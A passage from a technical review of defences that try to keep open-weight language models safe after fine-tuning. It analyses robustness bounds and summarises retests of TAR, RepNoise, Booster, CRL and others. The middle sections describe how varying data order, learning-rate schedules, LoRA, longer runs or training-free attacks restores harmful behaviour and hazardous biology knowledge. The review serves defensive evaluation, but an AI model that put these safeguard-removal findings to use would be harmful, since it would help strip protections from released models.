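One set of attacks may not contain another even when it seems to. A test of 1,000 updates covers attacks of 500 updates only if the tester also measures the model along the way. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness peaked partway through and then fell by a third. Full fine-tuning can change every weight that LoRA can, but the two methods update the weights differently, so a model that withstands one may not withstand the other.

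If $T$ extends beyond $S$, the developer needs to know how fast harm can grow. Suppose that harm differs by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two models. Take any model that $T$ can produce and compare it with the nearest model in $S$. Its harm is at most the harm of that neighbour plus $L$ times the distance between them, so

$$H_T \le H_S + L\,D,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance from a model in $T$ to the set $S$. If harm is at most 0.1 inside $S$, $L$ is 0.2, and the attack ends 2 units outside, harm is at most $0.1 + 0.2\times2 = 0.5$. The formula resembles the globalized robust counterpart, but there the planner imposes the rate as a requirement, whereas here someone has to prove it.

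In weight space this bound is usually too loose to help. Harm can't exceed 1, so in the example the bound rules out nothing for attacks that end 4.5 units or more outside $S$. Suppose that ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 can raise the harm of a model with 8 billion weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Those steps move the weights by at most about 9, so $L$ is at least $0.8/9$, or about 0.09. A thousand steps in random directions would cover a distance of about 28. If such a run ended 28 units outside $S$, the bound would be at least 2.6. The true $L$ may be much larger, because it must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the region, including slopes in directions that no training run would take.

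Some measures of harm have no finite $L$. If a model always picks the most probable token, a tiny change in the weights can change an answer from a refusal to harmful instructions. A rule that counts harm as zero once the model has lost too much ability also makes the measured harm jump. The developer can avoid both problems by letting the model sample its answers, measuring the expected harm, and dropping the rule about ability. Dropping the rule can only raise the measured harm, so the bound stays valid. Weights can also be rewritten so that every output stays the same but the model becomes more sensitive to further changes, and this is harder to deal with. For example, if the two-weight model $f(x)=abx$ is released with $b=0$, multiplying $a$ by 100 leaves the output at zero for every input but makes it 100 times as sensitive to $b$.

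The difficulty also arises outside neural networks. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) studies decisions that depend on predicted quantities and finds that classical robust models often give vacuous guarantees when the predictions lack rigorous error bounds.

### When the search for the worst case is weak

Both bounds start from $H_S$, the true worst case inside the set. For a language model, a developer knows only the worst harm a search has found, which may be lower than $H_S$. If the search found 0.1 but the true worst case is 0.6, the safeguard already fails inside $S$, and the bound for an attack 2 units outside is 1 instead of 0.5.

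A weak search is even more of a problem during training. The usual method finds the worst disturbance in $S$ and adjusts the model to lower the loss there. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the point where the maximum occurs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) points out that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search stops short of the maximum. Training can then lower the loss either by making the model more resistant or by making the search fail.

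Search failure has a long history in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers usually limit the alteration by one of three norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the $\ell_1$ norm the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An $\ell_1$ limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a great deal.

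Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand all three kinds of change. Its first layer learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. Most pixels in these images are black, so small changes to all of them had no effect. An attacker who may change a few pixels a lot can cross the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradients can't guide the attacker to the right pixels. This effect, called gradient masking, made the classifier look resistant when tested with gradient-based attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52 per cent.

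A low training loss did not mean that a classifier was resistant. A classifier trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes had a lower loss under gradient-based $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks than the classifiers trained specifically against those attacks. Yet it was not truly resistant, while the specialized classifiers seem to have been.

Fine-tuning defences can mislead a developer in the same way. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model with one choice of penalty, the attacker's loss rose only in the first few steps. Spectral deformation blocks ordinary training without removing any knowledge, and an informed attacker can undo it. A developer should therefore test with attacks that search differently from those used in training, not just longer versions of them.

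Some guarantees for altered inputs also don't depend on searching for attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that answer gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, no change with a Euclidean length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, this limit is about 1.16. The share is estimated from a sample, typically of 100,000 noisy copies, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, usually 0.1 per cent. The paper combines votes under two kinds of noise to cover $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes together.

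This approach is of little use for open weights. A developer could take a vote among many copies of a language model, each with noise added to its weights, but the guarantee would apply only to the result of the vote. An attacker who runs the model can skip the vote and use a single copy.

### Resisting several kinds of change at once

If protection doesn't extend from $S$ to $T$, training against both may not help, because Tramèr and Boneh proved that protection against two sets of attacks at once can be impossible. In their artificial task, a classifier must predict a label, $+1$ or $-1$, from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with an average only slightly above or below zero, but together the weak features are very informative.

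Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 99.9 per cent of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the sum by 600 and reverses it, but can't reverse the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the first attacker and fails against the second, and one that relies on the sum does the opposite. The theorem shows that no classifier does better overall:

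$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty + R_1\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12,$$

where $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are the error rates under the two attacks. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers $+1$ does equally well.

The conflict is less extreme on real images, where Tramèr and Boneh found that models resisting several kinds of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models that each resisted one kind. The theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning attacks conflict in this way, but moderate spectral deformation seemed to speed up attacks that used the optimizer Muon, which hints that they can.

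How the developer combines the attacks during training also matters. Maini and colleagues compared three methods of training against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ changes. They counted an image as correctly classified only if no attack succeeded on it.

| Training method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|
| Run three separate searches and train on the worst result | 42.1% | 34.9% |
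| Run three separate searches and train on all the results | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Run one search that picks the worst kind of change at every step | 58.4% | 47.0% |

Training on the worst result would target the right quantity if each search found the true worst case. On the photographs, it still did worse than training on all the results, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the training settling on a poor compromise. A single search that could use all three kinds of change did best on both datasets. The closest equivalent for fine-tuning would be a simulated attacker who can switch data, optimizer or learning rate during a run. TAR instead averages over separate attack set-ups.

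A model that resists two kinds of attack separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested classifiers trained against both $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations and shifts of the image. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 83.8 per cent when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, and 62.6 per cent when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both. On photographs, it fell from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

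A developer might show that a model stays safe after an attacker rewrites its weights and, separately, after 1,000 training updates. Neither result covers an attacker who rewrites the weights and then trains the model. An attack family should therefore include sequences of its permitted actions as well as each action on its own.

### Training against a broader set

Instead of listing attacks, a developer can look for one larger set that contains them all. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, reasoned that most attacks on images share a constraint, since the altered image must look the same to a person. They approximated this with a perceptual distance,

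$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of a neural network's internal activations on image $x$, suitably scaled. They checked the measure by showing people pairs of images and asking whether the two differed. Across types of attack, the average distance correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference ($r=0.94$).

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a classifier against changes within a fixed perceptual distance and tested it on five attacks not used in training, including warping and recolouring. It classified 32.5 per cent of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3 per cent for a classifier trained on $\ell_2$ changes and 0.5 per cent for one trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes. Much of this advantage arose because the set of changes used in training nearly contained the test attacks. Nearly every image that was vulnerable to $\ell_2$ changes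 or warping was also vulnerable to a perceptual attack.

The broader set was also much harder to defend against. The strongest perceptual attack tested reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4 per cent. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for a classifier with ordinary training.

An image classifier can be trained against imperceptible changes to its inputs. These changes do not alter the correct answer, so a classifier that withstands all of them could exist, as human vision does. A developer of open weights has no equivalent set of attacks to train against. The natural limit on a fine-tuning attacker is that the model must stay useful, but some useful models are harmful, so no release could make every model within that limit safe.

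### Making the model change less

A different approach is to train on a small set in a way that limits the damage outside it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, split a classifier into a part $h$ that computes features and a part that turns the features into an answer. They measure how much the features vary over a set of permitted changes $N$, a quantity written $V(h,N)$. To compute it, take every pair of versions of an input that $N$ permits, find the largest Euclidean distance between their features, and average this over all inputs. If $T$ contains $S$, then

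$$\text{loss}_T-\text{loss}_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the answer, and $\sigma$ how fast the answer can change with the features. The proof is short. The worst loss in $S$ is at least the loss on the unaltered input, because $S$ includes making no change. The worst loss in $T$ exceeds the loss on the unaltered input by at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between the features of the two inputs, and averaging over inputs gives the bound.

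This is the earlier distance bound, with distance measured between features. The developer still can't compute it without knowing $T$, so Dai and colleagues look for an expansion function $s$ such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor $h$ the developer might train. If $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the variation over $S$ is 0.1, and $s$ triples that variation, the extra loss is at most 0.3.

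An expansion function doesn't always exist. If $S$ contains only the unaltered input, every feature extractor has zero variation over $S$, however unstable it is over $T$. Testing refusals without any fine-tuning has the same problem, because releases that behave identically before training can respond very differently to it. For features that are a linear function of the input, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for changes limited by norms, as long as the linear function doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. They don't know whether this holds for neural networks, though a straight line with a modest slope fitted all 315 saved classifiers they measured for each training set.

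Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on variation to the training. For one classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes, this raised accuracy under a broader group of attacks from 2.48 to 12.59 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8 to 72.9 per cent. They admit that the bounds can be quite loose and may predict real losses poorly. Booster does something similar for weights by penalizing the slope of the harmful loss. Its protection against long attacks likewise depends on an unproven link between small and large changes.

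### When the defender doesn't know the set

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a defender can do without a description of the permitted changes. In one version of the problem, the defender sees each successful attack, learns the correct answer and updates the classifier. If some rule in the defender's class of candidate rules withstands every permitted change, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension of that class, whatever the changes are. This dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when one of the rules is always right. For 1,024 possible thresholds on a line, it is about 10, because the learner can halve the remaining candidates after each mistake.

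The defender has to be able to update the model, which Montasser and colleagues say is possible when it runs in the cloud or on devices that receive updates. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could learn from its failures like this. With open weights, the first success is enough, because the attacker keeps the altered model and can publish it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* has the same limitation:

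 the training method in that 2025 paper adapts an existing model to new kinds of attack, so someone has to be able to replace the model already in use.

Montasser and colleagues also consider a defender who can practise against an imperfect attack program before fixing the classifier. This defender can guarantee a low error rate against that program as long as the program doesn't adapt. If the attacker changes method after seeing the finished classifier, the error rate may be much higher. This is the gap between an attack-relative guarantee and a robust one.

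*Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner) assumes that the defender knows a list of candidate perturbation sets but not which one the attacker will use. The easiest case is a nested list, such as balls of increasing radius. The defender can then learn a good rule from ordinary examples if some rule in the class makes no errors under the attacker's true set and the class is not too flexible (finite VC dimension). The defender only needs to pick the largest set for which some rule still fits all the examples.

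If no rule is perfect, ordinary examples are not enough, even when the sets of attacks are nested. The best rule against small changes may differ from the best rule against large ones, and the defender can't tell from unaltered examples which changes to expect. Lechner and colleagues offer two remedies. The defender can use a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that either finds a successful attack or correctly reports that none exists, or the classifier can decline to answer when it detects an altered input.

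Neither remedy is available for open weights, because nobody has a perfect oracle for fine-tuning attacks and the attacker trains the model to stop declining to answer. The idea of nested sets is more useful, because an attacker with $1,000 can do anything that an attacker with $100 can. A developer who is unsure of the attacker's budget could choose the acceptable release that withstands the largest budget. If every release fails to some extent, the best choice may depend on the budget, so the developer needs evidence about what attackers can spend.

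Recent work on images has not closed the gap. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several threats, new training objectives, larger models and combinations of models, and concludes that the gains from all of them remain limited. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests classifiers on 12 attacks under the three norms and on common corruptions. It also cites earlier evidence that, for models trained from scratch, resistance to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with resistance to natural changes in the data.

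### How attacks on weights differ

| | Altered inputs | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the change | The image must still look the same to a person | The attacker's costs, and the need for a useful model |
| What one success affects | Usually one input | Every later request |
| What one search for the worst case involves | Perhaps 100 gradient steps on an image, repeated from several starting points | A whole training run, repeated for each choice of data and settings |
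| What new information the attacker adds | Usually none | Training examples |

False confidence in a defence is more likely when attackers can change a model's weights than when they can change only its inputs, because searching for successful attacks costs more. Even with 40 restarts on each image of a handwritten digit, gradient-based attacks missed weaknesses that Tramèr and Boneh found with other kinds of attack. Few developers can afford 40 long fine-tuning runs after every change to a defence.

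A weight attack is also a trajectory, in which each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can build up. Suppose that two attackers start from the same release and use plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$. One uses the data that the developer defended against, and the other uses slightly different data. At any given weights their gradients differ by at most $\epsilon$, and each gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The distance $d_t$ between the two models after $t$ steps then satisfies

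$$d_{t+1}\le(1+\eta\beta)\,d_t+\eta\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t\le\frac{\epsilon}{\beta}\Big[(1+\eta\beta)^t-1\Big].$$

With $\eta\beta=0.01$ and $\eta\epsilon=0.001$, the bound on the distance between the two runs is 0.09 after 64 steps, 14 after 500 and about 2,100 after 1,000. Real runs may stay much closer together. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), the distance after 1,000 steps would be at most 1. But a language model's loss is not convex, so a proof that covers 64 steps on one dataset gives almost no guarantee about 1,000 steps on a similar one.

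If the second attacker's data is very different, $\epsilon$ is as large as the gradients, and the bound is loose from the start. A fine-tuning attacker can teach the model something new, whereas an image attacker can only exploit weaknesses that the classifier already has. Even a model with no weaknesses at release can therefore become harmful after fine-tuning. So a model that resists relearning from one set of papers may still relearn from a better set.

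Finally, an image attacker can change a picture only so far, because once a picture of a cat looks like a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has not been fooled. A fine-tuning attacker can keep changing the weights for as long as the model remains useful and the money lasts. The set $T$ therefore has no natural boundary close to the released weights, and evidence that a defence works beyond $S$ has to come from running attacks outside $S$.

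## How have fine-tuning defences fared against attacks they were not built for?

Few designers test their defences on attacks very different from those they had in mind. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), experiments with defences such as Vaccine and Booster have mainly used harmful examples like those in the defensive training, and no one has yet systematically tested robustness to other data. Most of the evidence about unfamiliar attacks comes from researchers who tried to break finished defences.

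### Rerunning the designers' own tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic retest. They chose RepNoise and TAR because the designers of both had stated which attacker they assumed and when the defence would fail. The retest kept to those assumptions by allowing the attacker only to fine-tune, mostly at learning rates the designers had already tried. Qi and colleagues varied details that the designers had held fixed.

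| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the examples | At two of three learning rates, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model | In all three attacks, the best of five runs recovered most of the hazardous knowledge |
| Training code | With a standard library, attacks succeeded more consistently | Attacks became more stable and generally more successful |
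| Learning-rate schedule | – | An attack that sometimes failed became reliable |
| Prompt format, with no fine-tuning | – | The biology score of the first released version rose from about 25 to over 45 per cent |
| Training data without the hazardous content | 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour | Text that TAR was supposed to leave alone restored much of the biology score |

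The order of the examples matters because an attacker can try several orders and keep the best result. RepNoise's designers had switched off shuffling, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. If a random order breaks a safeguard 30 per cent of the time, a tester who tries one order will probably conclude that the safeguard holds, but an attacker who tries five has an 83 per cent chance of breaking it.

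TAR's designers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the other raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the retest, the most successful run of each attack passed 60 per cent, not far below the undefended model's 70. The designers' figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they were plausible but not the worst results for the defence.

The result for the schedule suggests that TAR worked by making the first few steps of an attack unstable. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradients in those steps were enormous, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues used a schedule that avoided this instability, the attacker's loss fell smoothly towards zero. This effect resembles gradient masking in image classifiers.

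Other defences are sensitive to the attacker's settings too. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the average success rate of attacks on Vaccine was 28 per cent under one choice of training settings and 77 per cent under another. For Booster, the average was 46 per cent under one choice and 82 per cent under another.

The last row of the table casts doubt on whether "unlearning" removes knowledge. Fine-tuning can't teach a model facts that are missing from the examples, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. By contrast, training the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* on encyclopedia articles did not give them the knowledge they had never learned.

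TAR's designers fixed the weakness to prompt format in a second version, after finding that biology text had got into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. In a longer version of the paper, Qi and colleagues report that the model defended with this second version often gave garbled answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 5 per cent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74 per cent for the undefended model. The defence also weakened the model's protection against kinds of misuse it was not built to prevent, raising compliance with requests in a general test of harmful behaviour from 22 per cent to 32 per cent.

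They also object to how TAR's designers averaged their results. Of the 28 attacks in the original paper, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave the score at 27 per cent and two raise it to 65, the average is still below 30.

They advise confining claims to a threat model narrow enough to test thoroughly, and compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts. They say that protection against careless users would still be progress if the designers made clear that they claimed nothing more.

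Tamirisa and colleagues followed some of this advice in the later version of their paper. They thank five of the retest's authors for discussions, give 500 steps as an example attacker budget, and run each attack with three random seeds. They still present the average over attacks as the main result. They also expect that future work could easily fix TAR's weakness to LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates, because they had already fixed one weakness by adding the relevant attack to training.

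### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of attack

Hossain and colleagues searched for the worst case across many more models. Six of their nine kinds of attack fine-tune on harmful examples, two fine-tune on harmless text, and one alters internal activations while the model is running. For each model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 settings, with learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001 and up to 1,024 steps. It kept the most harmful result among those where the model's exam score fell by no more than 10 per cent. They used fixed settings for the activation attack because each run took seven or eight times as much computing resources.

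The most damaging attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. The kind of harmful fine-tuning made little difference, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the best method. One kind did the most damage to 14 of the models and averaged 0.84 across all 21, but full fine-tuning on plain harmful examples averaged 0.82 and LoRA averaged 0.81.

Even these scores are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. In a separate test on one model, using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 raised the best LoRA result from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Larger models were no safer under the same LoRA attack, with Llama-3 scoring 0.93 at 70 billion weights and 0.83 at 8 billion.

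Raising the limit on lost ability to 20 per cent increased the measured harm most for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit, the search reduced Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59 to 18 per cent; guessing would score about 10 per cent. The limit is also imprecise because the exam had only 560 questions. A score of 45 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, and the limit allows a fall of 4.5 points, so chance probably put some attacks on the wrong side of the limit.

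Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with a defence installed. One of these defences, CRL, groups the model's activations on harmful requests together so that the model can't give detailed answers. Its designers built it to resist altered prompts and activations. When Hossain and colleagues installed CRL themselves on a similar model, it reduced the success of a prompt attack from 15 to 5 per cent. But the released version averaged 0.85 across the malicious tampering attacks, the same as the undefended model, so CRL's protection against altered prompts did not extend to harmful fine-tuning. The released version did somewhat better than the undefended model after fine-tuning on harmless text (0.26 compared with 0.35).

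TAR reduced the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the model refused 38 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended model. But TAR had already lowered the exam score from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack, and accepting correct answers in the wrong format raised it only to 24 per cent. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from lost competence. Because the limit on lost ability is relative to the score before the attack, someone attacking TAR only had to keep the exam score above about 16 per cent.

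Hossain and colleagues also installed seven defences themselves on three models with 8 billion weights each, mostly using the designers' settings. Four of these, including Booster, CRL and SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended figure on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. T-Vaccine reduced both Llama models' exam scores to below 10 per cent, yet attacks still made the models harmful.

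A designer could object that settings chosen for one model may not suit another. SDD, for example, had little effect until the researchers used a learning rate 40 times the published one. They therefore ran a further experiment with two of the defences tuned to each model.

### Tuned for a weak attack, tested against a strong one

The experiment tested Booster and a simplified version of TAR that simulates one training step instead of 64. The researchers weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful data, and searched for its most damaging settings on each of three undefended models. They then tried 30 settings of each defence and kept the one that left the model least harmful after this attack. Finally, they searched again for the most damaging weak and strong attacks on each tuned defence, so that the attacker could respond to the defence.

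Tuning the defences helped against the weak attack. With tuning, Booster lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned settings also reduced the model's ability less than the default settings did. But under the strong attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defences on all three models, with or without tuning.

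This is the most direct evidence so far on whether protection extends from one set of attacks to another. The model, the defence, the judge and the type of fine-tuning stayed the same, while the attacker's budget and share of harmful data grew. On Qwen3-8B, the worst harm the search found rose from 0.07 for attacks in the set used for tuning to at least 0.82 for attacks outside it. The defence worked on the smaller set, so bad settings or faulty software can't explain the failure.

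With the toolkit's standard batch size of 16, the weak attack trains on about 20 harmful examples, while the strong one can train on more than 16,000, counting repeats. The experiment tested nothing in between, so it doesn't show where Booster's protection ended. Booster might have failed at 100 steps or lasted for 900. The weak attack resembles what a careless customer might upload, with a few bad examples among many ordinary ones, so a low score against it could still be useful for assessing that risk.

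The result also doesn't show that a defence tuned against the strong attack would fail, because the researchers did not tune one. Both defences simulate only one step of an attack, and simulating more steps may protect against longer attacks. Henderson and colleagues' defence withstood attacks about 60 times as long as the simulated ones, though only for one task in a tiny model. In current language models, however, harmfulness rose in all 72 of the longer attacks that Zloczower and colleagues ran.

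### Does resistance to one attack predict resistance to another?

If resistance to one attack predicted resistance to others, a developer could run a few tests that take little compute and infer the results of the rest. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sixty-four of the models came from eight unlearning methods, with each model saved at eight points during training, and the other was the released version of TAR. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks were short, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

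The table gives scores on the hazardous biology questions for the best version of each of five methods, and a conversation score as a check on ordinary ability.

| Method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
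| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

No prompt attack had much effect on models defended with representation rerouting or RepNoise, but tampering restored most of their missing knowledge. Good results against prompt attacks are therefore almost no evidence that a defence resists fine-tuning. It is safer to infer prompt resistance from fine-tuning results, because the more damaging of two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, it also did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose internal work most of the researchers could not see.

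Che and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to how much each attack raised each model's score. This method looks for a few combined measures that account for most of the variation. Three measures accounted for 89 per cent of it, so results for some attacks contain information about others. But the most important measure separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, and those two also differed considerably from each other. A developer therefore can't infer resistance to harmful fine-tuning from the other tests, or resistance to one kind of harmful fine-tuning from another.

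The 89 per cent figure probably overstates how predictable attacks are in general. All the models came from the same original model, and snapshots from the same training run resemble one another. The analysis also weighted each model by how well it combined unlearning with ordinary ability. TAR, the only method that mostly resisted fine-tuning, scored 0.09 on this measure, compared with 0.96 for representation rerouting, so it had little influence on the result.

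Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's biology score by more than 10 points. These attacks ran for at most 16 steps, fewer than the 64-step attacks used in the original TAR training, so the result is compatible with the failures that Qi and colleagues found using 1,000-step attacks. TAR's conversation score of 1.2 also makes its resistance much less valuable.

### Attacks without any training

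Many fine-tuning defences assume that the attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. But a model that has only learned to refuse may already have the harmful knowledge, and an attacker may be able to extract it without training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this possibility on two defences, TAR and SEAM. Success rates were mostly below 10 per cent before the attacks and between 16 and 96 per cent afterwards, depending on the defence, the model and the test. TAR usually held up better than SEAM. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the strongest single attack succeeded on 26 per cent of requests against TAR and 73 per cent against SEAM.

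These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success. The researchers tried up to 96 settings and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of them worked, whereas someone who wants one altered model has to choose one setting. The results don't contradict TAR's stated claim, since Tamirisa and colleagues considered only attackers who fine-tune, but they matter to a developer who hopes that TAR will prevent misuse of a released model.

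Kuo and colleagues then trained a defence against one of these attacks, which makes it possible to check for transfer in the opposite direction.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success of the attack without training | Success of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 77% |
| TAR | 83% | 50% |
| The new defence | 65% | 77% |
| Both | 67% | 43% |

The new defence gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR kept most of each defence's benefit, so the two goals did not conflict here in the way that Tramèr and Boneh's theorem allows. But the combined model still failed on two thirds of requests under one attack and more than two fifths under the other.

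Another 2026 study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also found that attacks involving no training greatly increased harmful answers. It tested three models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into its main training.

### Three explanations for the failures

One explanation is that the designers guarded against too few attacks. The tuned version of Booster on Qwen3-8B fits this best, because it did well against the weak attack even after the attacker had searched for new settings. CRL's failure against fine-tuning and TAR's failure against attacks without training also fit, since their designers had prepared for other attacks. Guarding against more attacks might help, provided that some useful release can withstand them all.

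Another possible explanation is that the defensive training simulated too weak an attacker, even for the set of attacks the designers had chosen. Booster simulates one fine-tuning step, while the weak attack lasts up to 64 steps. On Llama-3-8B, the tuned version of Booster still had a harmfulness of 0.41 after that attack, so it was not secure even against that small set. TAR's unstable early training may have a similar cause. If most of the simulated attackers started abruptly, the model could defeat them by making the first steps explode, without learning much about how to resist a more careful attacker. If this explanation is right, the remedy would be a stronger simulated attacker.

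A defence can also fail against attacks that its designers claimed it would resist. RepNoise failed with the same data and learning rates as in the original tests when the examples came in a different order. TAR is harder to classify because its designers trained it on 64-step attacks but originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. The 1,000-step attacks in the retest were well within that claim but far longer than the attacks used in training. TAR's designers could have made their claim true by narrowing it, whereas RepNoise's designers would first have needed more test runs to find out what they could claim.

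For most of the failures, the published experiments don't show whether the defence was trained against too small a set of attacks or too weak a simulated attacker. Testing this would require training the same defence against the strong attack, first with short simulations and then with much longer ones. If harmfulness fell as the simulations grew longer, the weak simulated attacker would explain the failure. If it stayed near 0.8 however long the simulations were, the method might be unable to protect against so large a set of attacks, or there might be no useful release that withstands them all.

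## What should a tamper-resistance claim state, and how should it be tested?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The warning was written with altered images in mind, but it applies equally to fine-tuning. The claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is trivially false if it covers any amount of training, and impossible to refute if the developer can dismiss a successful attack by saying it used more training than they meant.

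### Claims and findings in different units

Casper and colleagues found a gap between designers' claims and outsiders' results, but its size depends partly on units, because designers often count harmful examples while outsiders count updates. In batches of 32, ten thousand examples make about 310 updates, which is no more than the several hundred that the best defences withstood when outsiders attacked them. Hossain and colleagues cite the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much larger.

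Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR mostly under the designers' own assumptions, so their results are better evidence that designers overestimate their defences. Casper and colleagues add that methods that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. Reporting only a step count would leave out that loss too.

### What to state

| Part of the claim | What can go wrong without it |
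|---|---|
| The safeguard, and the exact model that has it | Readers apply a result about biology to hacking |
| The test of harmfulness, and the score that counts as a broken safeguard | Two testers reach opposite verdicts on the same model |
| The capability floor, below which an attack has failed | A ruined model passes for a safe one |
| The attacker's data | The attacker teaches the model something the tests did not include |
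| The optimizers allowed, and the effort spent on tuning them | A badly chosen learning rate makes a weak safeguard look strong |
| Which weights the attacker may train | Readers assume that resistance to full fine-tuning extends to LoRA |
| What the attacker may do before training | Rewriting the weights speeds up the attack without using any updates |
| The budget, in computation or in money at a stated price and date | A thousand updates may mean 8,000 examples or 128,000 |

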